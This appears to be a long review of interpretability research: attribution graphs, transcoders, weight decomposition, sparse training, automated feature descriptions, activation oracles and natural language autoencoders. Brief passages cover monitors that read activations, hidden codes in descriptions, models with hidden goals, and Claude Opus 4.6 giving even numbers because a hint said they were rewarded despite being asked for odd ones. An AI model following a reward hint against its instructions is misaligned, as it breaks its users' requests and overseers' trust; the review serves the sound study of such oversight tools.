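| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

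Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside this two-step one. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

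Lindsey and colleagues selected this example from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even in those cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

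### What the graphs miss

Fixed attention patterns cause some of the failures. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Much older work on small transformers had explained this step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the previous "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

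In other cases, most nodes are error terms. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal. They call this unexplained part of the computation "dark matter". It would especially matter to an auditor for prompts like this, since people who want to misuse a model often write prompts unlike its normal text.

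The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, a researcher has to find out what suppressed those features, but the default graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an unknown one.

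Features can be too specific as well. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for one feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, a larger dictionary can reduce the error while making the description needlessly long.

Spreading a feature across layers can also hide part of the mechanism. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder did not show. If the model does work that way, the shorter account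 is wrong about the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps without changing the behaviour. Suppose a network first detects A and then uses A to compute B. A cross-layer feature for A can write the results of both steps, so the transcoder needs no second feature, which reduces the penalty for active features. The paper finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage such rewrites, and it gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

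Dictionaries of this kind are expensive but affordable for a company. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train them for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. A dictionary of 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the model with 2 billion parameters, and a dictionary of 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the model with 9 billion. The second model is 4.5 times as large, but its dictionary takes about 18 times as long, partly because the estimate assumes three times as much training text.

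### Decomposing the weights

A transcoder is a new network that imitates the original, so it can learn a different method for getting the same outputs. Another approach is to divide up the original weights. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), needed too much compute for anything but small models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the same year, needed less, but its main tests were also on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third version and applied it to a complete language model. Sharkey co-wrote the paper, and most of the work took place at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

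The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The toy car neuron has weights (2, 2) for windows and wheels and a constant of −3. We could split its weights into (2, 0), which reads windows, and (0, 2), which reads wheels. For a photograph of a car, both parts matter, because removing either one lowers the total from 1 to −1 and makes the neuron inactive. Neither part matters for a photograph of a bicycle, because the neuron is already inactive at −1 and removing the wheel part only lowers the total to −3.

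Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to have four properties, which they turn into five loss terms:

| Property | Requirement | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights | Size of whatever is left over |
| Minimality | Few parts matter for any one input | Total importance of the parts |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Weakening the unimportant parts, in any combination, leaves the output the same | Change in the output under random weakening, and under the worst weakening the method can find (two terms) |
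| Simplicity | Each part does as little as possible | An extra charge for parts that matter often |

A second network estimates the importance g of each part at each position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). During training, the method multiplies every part by a number m between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays as it is and a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The output should hardly change, whatever the values of m.

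Without this requirement, the method could invent a separate part for every training text, designed to give the right output for that text when all other parts are absent. The result would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The requirement prevents this because the other parts may return at any strength, and thousands of invented parts would then interfere with one another and spoil the output. It also handles parts that cancel out. If one part adds 3 to a result and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

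Testing every combination is impossible, so stochastic parameter decomposition picked random ones. The 2026 version also searches for the combination that does the most damage, which is why it is called "adversarial parameter decomposition".

The simplicity term discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs. A part that matters at n positions adds a penalty of roughly n × log₂(1 + n). One part that matters at 1,000 positions adds about 9,970, while two parts that each matter at 500 different positions add about 8,970 together. Splitting the part in two therefore lowers the penalty, even though the total number of uses is the same.

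### How much of the model the parts keep

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 of the parts in use, or about 2%, matter at any one position.

They measured accuracy by how far through its own training the original model had the same loss as the decomposed one. The results depend heavily on what happens to the unimportant parts:

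| Parts included | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% figure would pass Greenblatt's proposed standard of 75%, but it comes from using every part on every input, which makes the description a list of the model's weights in another form. The short description, with about 200 parts per position, keeps 12% at best. Greenblatt's standard also requires people to understand the parts, so 12% is an upper limit on how well this decomposition would do.

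Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' autoencoder replaced only one layer, while the new method covers nearly the whole model, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. But GPT-4 is much larger, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

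The parts are also less reliable than intended. In a search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, the divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. So some of these combinations can completely change what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that no sensible description would include, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

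The method has two advantages over transcoders. First, giving it more capacity doesn't cause feature splitting. Across an eightfold range of capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by one count, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. Second, it handles attention. In one layer, a pair of parts makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduces that attention. A researcher who studied each head separately would have seen only pieces of this mechanism.

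The advantage in accuracy is less certain. Replacing all four MLPs with the parts gave a lower loss than replacing them with transcoders, for the same number of active units. But the researchers had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. With the same training objective, neither method was consistently better, although the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they weren't trained on.

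### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also made attribution graphs, and one graph shows how a short explanation can mislead. Given "The princess lost", their model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. They searched for the smallest set of parts that still produces "her" when everything else is removed, and found six. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

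The six parts are easy to understand, and on their own they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when an adversarial search brought back other parts at damaging strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005.

They then repeated the search, requiring the result to survive such interference, and needed 150 parts. The earlier six were enough to promote "her" but did not suppress the computations that favour other words. Even the 150 were incomplete, since the adversarial search still reduced the probability to 0.443. The researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts.

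They suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else at once. If so, many published circuits are too short. These circuits may correctly include what pushes the model towards an answer but leave out most of the computation that makes the answer reliable.

### Training a network to be sparse

A third approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start, rather than take apart a tangled one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

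They then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. They removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects that a mark is present and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow the whole circuit, including the attention step that Anthropic's graphs leave out.

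On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. For a network of a given size, more zero weights made the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

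The method also produces a new model, which may learn something different from an existing model even if both are trained on the same data. A company therefore can't use the new model to find out whether a system it already sells has a hidden goal. The researchers reported preliminary attempts to link a sparse model to an existing one, layer by layer, so that changes in one could be carried over to the other. Such a link would also be an approximation and would introduce its own errors.

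### Accuracy, length, scale and cost

| | Cross-layer transcoders | Decomposed weights | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object explained | Existing model, with attention patterns taken as given | Existing model, including attention | The new sparse model |
| Accuracy | Same top token on 50% of harder prompts (18-layer model) | 8–27% of training compute | No reconstruction error |
| Length | 88–235 active features per token | About 205 active parts per token | Circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models |
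| Largest model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 million parameters | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Cost | About 3,844 H100 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters | A second network to estimate importance, plus repeated searches for damaging combinations | 100–1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is better. The lengths aren't comparable either, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's 235 features cover only its MLPs, while the 205 parts cover both the MLPs and the attention layers of a much smaller model.

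The methods differ more clearly in the size of the models they have worked on. Only transcoders have produced explanations of a commercial model's behaviour, and that model was a lightweight one from 2024. The main advance of 2026 decomposed the weights of a whole language model, but that model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the larger Gemma model in Anthropic's cost estimates. The paper lists larger models as future work and says they will probably require better searches and better estimates of importance. The methods that avoid the transcoder's main faults have therefore succeeded only on models too small to have the abilities that worry safety researchers.

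### From one prompt to the whole network

Sharkey wanted a description of the whole network, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Transcoders have weights between features that stay the same for every prompt, and in principle these could serve as a general wiring diagram. But many of these weights are interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

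Ameisen and colleagues could remove much of the interference by accounting for how often features are active together. But this correction can delete a connection that matters, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. They had more success when they restricted the diagram to a narrow task. For the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense. For instance, some features that recognise a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 connect to features for sums that end in 5.

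Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build a general description of a model from explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second. If the parts that are unimportant for a text can be set to any strength without changing the output, a model containing both sets should give the right output on both texts. Researchers could then merge explanations text by text, first for a narrow task such as choosing pronouns and eventually for everything the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust the parts have to be for this to work, or whether theirs are robust enough.

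Merging the parts into one set would still not decompile the network. The graphs in both lines of research show how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. To do that, researchers would also need to describe how the parts combine at each neuron's cut-off and in the attention layers. Bushnaq and colleagues have early evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, and they call this evidence encouraging but far from definitive.

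## Describing the parts automatically and scoring the descriptions

Decomposition produces thousands or millions of parts, identified only by number. The next step is to describe in words what each part does. Researchers had started to automate this step a year before Sharkey's proposal, but he considered the resulting labels too shallow.

### Shallow and deep descriptions

A shallow description relates a feature only to the network's input or only to its output. Sharkey sketched a procedure that starts with shallow descriptions and deepens them using three loops. The forward loop describes what activates each layer's features in terms of earlier layers, and the backward loop describes what those features cause in terms of later layers. The iterative loop repeats the other two so that each description can build on the ones already written.

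Take an invented network with three layers that labels photographs. Layer 1 has one feature for small arcs that bend like an arch and another for small arcs that bend like a bowl. Layer 2 has a single curve detector, with a weight of 2 on arch arcs and −2 on bowl arcs. Layer 3 is the output, where the curve detector raises the score for "bridge". The photographs themselves count as layer 0. The first round includes these steps:

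| Loop | Layer described | In terms of | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | Photographs | "Small arch arcs" and "small bowl arcs" |
| Forward | 2 | Photographs | "Arches" |
| Forward | 2 | Layer 1 | "Arches, suppressed by bowl-shaped curves" |
| Backward | 2 | Output | "Evidence for a bridge" |
| Backward | 1 | Layer 2 | "Bowl arcs count against an arch" |

The label "arches" comes from the photographs that activate the detector most, and those would hardly show that bowl-shaped curves suppress it. The detector's total is 0 for a blank wall and −2 for a bowl, but it is inactive for both because it sets negative totals to zero. The difference is easy to see in the weights.

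In the second round, the description of "bridge" can use the curve detector's improved description, "an arch with no opposite curve nearby". Unlike the label "arches", this description predicts that the network should miss a bridge over still water, because the bridge's reflection is bowl-shaped and brings the total to 2 − 2 = 0.

Researchers found this suppression in InceptionV1's real curve detectors by reading the weights. Sharkey counted their work as an early attempt at deep description, but it went in only one direction, since it didn't describe the early curve detectors in terms of the larger curves they help to detect.

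Sharkey left the step "describe these features in terms of those" mostly undefined. It might mean looking at the inputs that activate a feature most, making predictions from the weights, or intervening on the network, and he expected the eventual procedure to look quite different from his sketch. It could also take a lot of work, because a network with L layers has L(L + 1) pairs of layers to cover in each round (12 for the toy network, 342 for one with 18 layers), and each layer may have a very large number of features. He didn't say when deep description would be complete. Researchers have since built methods that mostly automate single steps of the loops.

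### Explain, simulate and score

The best-known way to automate the labels is older than the proposal. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
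2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score. The researchers compare the predicted activations with the real ones, usually by their correlation. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The second step makes the score more than a subjective judgment. A vague explanation such as "various words" gives the simulator no useful information, so it predicts poorly.

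OpenAI ran the method on all 307,200 neurons. According to its summary of the work, just over 1,000 explanations (about a third of one per cent) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Scores also rose with more capable explainers, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

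A high score can hide a gap in the explanation. Suppose a feature has these activations on a five-word text, and the explanation is "the word 'wheel'":

| | The | old | wheel | lost | air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2 and the simulated ones 1.6. Using the deviations from those averages, the correlation is

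48 / √(48 × 51.2) ≈ 0.97

The explanation scores close to the maximum but misses one of the two words on which the feature fires. Strong activations dominate the calculation, so missing a second, weaker meaning lowers the score only slightly. Correlation also ignores scale. If the simulator predicted 0, 0, 4, 0, 1, the score would be a perfect 1, even though every prediction would be half the true activation.

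These explanations are also shallow in Sharkey's sense, since they describe a neuron only as a function of the input text. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be part of a sentence counter. The explanation and score would be the same in both cases, and a researcher could distinguish them only by examining the neuron's effects. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism that produces the activation.

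### Cheaper scores and their blind spots

Simulating every token takes too much compute for dictionaries with millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline with five scores that take less compute. Two of them, both described in *Group-SAE* (2024), have become common. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing scoring, it does this for particular tokens within a passage, which makes fuzzing closer to simulation.

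The pipeline in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) described and scored 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. At that rate, describing and scoring the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in one layer of GPT-4 would cost about $1.5 million, or about $150,000 without the scores. A large company could afford this, but the descriptions would be shallow.

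The same pipeline tested each description on 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. This balance inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, always about bicycle wheels, and its description is "vehicles", which 2% of ordinary passages mention. In the test, the scoring model correctly accepts all 50 passages about bicycle wheels and wrongly accepts one of the other 50, so it is right 99% of the time. But among 10,000 ordinary passages, about 200 mention vehicles and the feature fires on only one of them, so nearly every prediction that the feature is active would be wrong. Harder counterexamples, such as passages about trains, would reveal the problem.

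Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which tests whether the effects of changing a feature make sense. They found it explains some features that the other methods miss. This is reasonable, since a feature near the output may have a simple effect, such as making a closing bracket more likely, even if its inputs follow no simple pattern.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) included such effects in the description itself. They identified the tokens a feature makes more likely, either by strengthening the feature and comparing the outputs, or by multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Descriptions based on these tokens captured a feature's effects better than descriptions based on inputs, and descriptions that combined the two were best at capturing both what activates a feature and what it affects. In Sharkey's terms, a combined description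 takes one forward step, from the input to the feature, and one backward step, from the output to the feature, but leaves out the features in between.

A single request to GPT-4 produces a guess, whereas an agent can choose its own next step, such as writing a test for its guess and revising the guess after seeing the result. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses about the features of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and can run its own Python code. Researchers at Anthropic have given similar tools to agents that investigate whole models. In principle an agent could also work through the loops by moving to neighbouring features whenever a description depends on them. But an agent that ranks its hypotheses by a weak score will settle on descriptions that score well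 because of the score's flaws.

### Two controls

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in two ways. The first test treated "this neuron represents years" as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to years and on no others. It can fail by missing some of those texts or by activating on others, and a single score can blur the two errors. The second test treated the explanation as a causal claim that intervening on the neuron would change whatever in the network depends on the concept of years. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or none of the predicted effect.

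These poor results may be partly due to the choice of neurons as the parts to describe. If superposition spreads the concept of a year over many neurons, changing one of them will have little effect, however good its label is. The causal result is therefore evidence against using neurons as parts at least as much as against automatic descriptions, and features from a dictionary might do better. The choice of neurons is a weaker explanation for the error rates, because an explanation of a neuron with several meanings could have listed them all.

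In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) ran a control by training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. They then used an automatic pipeline to describe and score the features, and the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

One reply is that a random network still receives real text. Random weights scramble the tokens but mostly keep them distinguishable, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on the word "wheel", and the description of that feature will be true. The result also doesn't rule out that trained networks have more abstract features as well. But then a high score can't be evidence that a description has captured something the network learned. To show that, researchers would also have to show that the features are more abstract than a random network's, or that the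 trained network's performance depends on them.

### Running the network on its descriptions

In late 2025, Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, described a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. As in Greenblatt's bet, the network has to keep its performance when it runs on activations that a simulator predicts from the explanations.

In the "wheel" example, the network would run with activations of 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, so it would lose the feature at "air". Suppose this lowers the probability it gives to the correct next word from 0.5 to 0.1 and has no effect elsewhere. The loss at that word rises from −ln 0.5 = 0.69 to −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and the average over the five words rises by 0.32. That is slightly more than the rise from 3.00 to 3.30 that corresponded to 15% of the training compute in the earlier calculation. If the weak activation at "air" has no influence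 on later layers, the loss stays the same and the short explanation passes. Correlation can't distinguish between these cases. A simulator that halves every activation also fails this test, and a pass would mean little for a random network because it has no performance to preserve.

No one is close to passing it. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones to see any progress. He considers this healthy, because measures that no method yet satisfies give researchers a direction to work in. He also says that in his own team's weight-sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits. Even networks trained to be simple would therefore be hard to describe completely.

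The outcome also depends on the simulator. GPT-4 interprets the word "wheel" as a reader would, but a simulator trained together with the explainer could learn that "wheel" stands for something else. The network would then perform well using explanations that mislead readers. This became a practical problem once researchers began training models to describe activations.

### Models that answer questions about activations

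These models take a whole activation vector, with everything superimposed in it, and produce text without needing a list of parts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word ("tree") without ever saying it. The oracle named the word when given that model's activations.

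An oracle needs training examples with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the three usual sources. The first is conversations in which a hidden instruction fixes some property of the assistant's reply, so researchers can pair the activations with questions about that property. The second is yes-or-no classification tasks. The third is the task of predicting the text just before or after the activations, which requires no labels.

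It is hard to show that an oracle's answer comes from the model's internal processing. An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle could reconstruct that text, reason about it as any reader would, and give a good answer that contains no information about what the model did with the text. Secret words avoid this problem because the secret is in the fine-tuned weights, not in the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads activations can do better than one that reads the transcript only on secrets of this kind.

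Oracles also produce made-up answers. One oracle, asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Such inventions can be hard to spot because the question itself suggests what kind of answer would sound right. In tests at Anthropic, simple rewordings of a question also shifted oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

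### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for both questions and known answers. Their autoencoder has the same aim as a sparse one, to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. It consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between the two, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

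FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many texts. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor start as copies of the model. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so without preparation it produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.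 A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. After this training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the finished descriptions for a hidden code. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, and the FVE fell only slightly, so the information was not in the exact wording.

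They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". According to the description at the line break, the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the intervention worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

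In a second experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and adding the difference to the activation, made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention the answer it produced, so it could not have worked just by inserting that answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such experiments connect an internal state to the model's choice, but dispute that they show what the state is. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The original state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the intervention would push all three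 in the same direction.

The method takes a lot of computation. Training the autoencoder for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one layer's activations at every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens.

### Invented descriptions

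The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, claims about people or other named things 28%, and claims about details 24%. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

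Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, and deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though only on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method. But they could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. A claim that the model suspects a trick is about its internal processing, and nobody knows how often such claims are false.

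A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being correct, just as a number plate can identify a car without describing its engine. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the two halves of the method worked together. Simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations into categories.

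*How robust are natural language autoencoders* contains the most direct experiment. It trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start, and the other had a warm start on false statements that Claude wrote about related topics, such as that a Latin American craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged the claims in the descriptions that the trained autoencoders produced.

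| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructs almost as well as the first, although its descriptions are 99.3% implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the normal autoencoder's reconstruction but made its descriptions less accurate.

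One possible reason is that a few true fragments provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when instructed to invent everything, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possible reason is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way. If "Portuguese fishing villages" reliably stands for Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn the correspondence. Paraphrasing the description or translating it into French would not expose such a code, because both preserve the meaning that carries it.

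The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and even its normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. It also found that when every description in the warm start ended with Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. Training removes inventions that are the same for every text, but there is no incentive to remove those that help to tell texts apart.

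### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims to the training objective. For the last 50 steps of training on Qwen3-8B, a language model checked claims against the text, rewarding those it could verify and penalising those it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the reward from the beginning, the verbaliser learned to hedge, and its descriptions became vague. Such a judge can only check claims about the text, so the method does not directly prevent invented claims about the model's processing.

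They therefore built tests in which the right answer is known but isn't stated in the text. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify the historical period in which an author was writing, or an essay writer's native language. For nearly every phrasing of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations may well contain knowledge that the model can't report when asked. But the verbaliser is also a language model and may draw some of the conclusions itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than an activation contains.

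A second test measured whether a judge could tell from a description why the model made an error. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose that option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. The judge then had to answer the same question from the description alone. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite similar results by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

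Sharkey and colleagues want understanding to provide predictions of that kind. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case no description of that activation could help. An account of the mechanism would cover both prompts, because it describes how the output depends on the input. A verbaliser only describes what an activation contains at one point, without showing which part of the activation led to which claim in the description or how later layers use the activation.

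Some of Bazzani and Mossing's other scores fell as training continued, including those for descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Training will favour quoting the question over describing the calculation method if the quotation helps the reconstructor more.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower method that replaces free text with a list of candidate phrases, ranked by how well each phrase's direction matches the activation. One check keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in an activation from another text. If the ranking stays the same, it came from the candidates rather than the activation. Because the method can only return phrases on the list, it avoids made-up explanations but misses any concept the list leaves out.

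### Processing that may have no words

A verbaliser can report only what can be put into words. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to find the part of a model's activity that can be put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

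Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. The lens doesn't use a trained verbaliser, which could produce a made-up description. But if the theory fits, most of the processing happens outside the part the lens can read, so a description built from verbalisable concepts would omit it.

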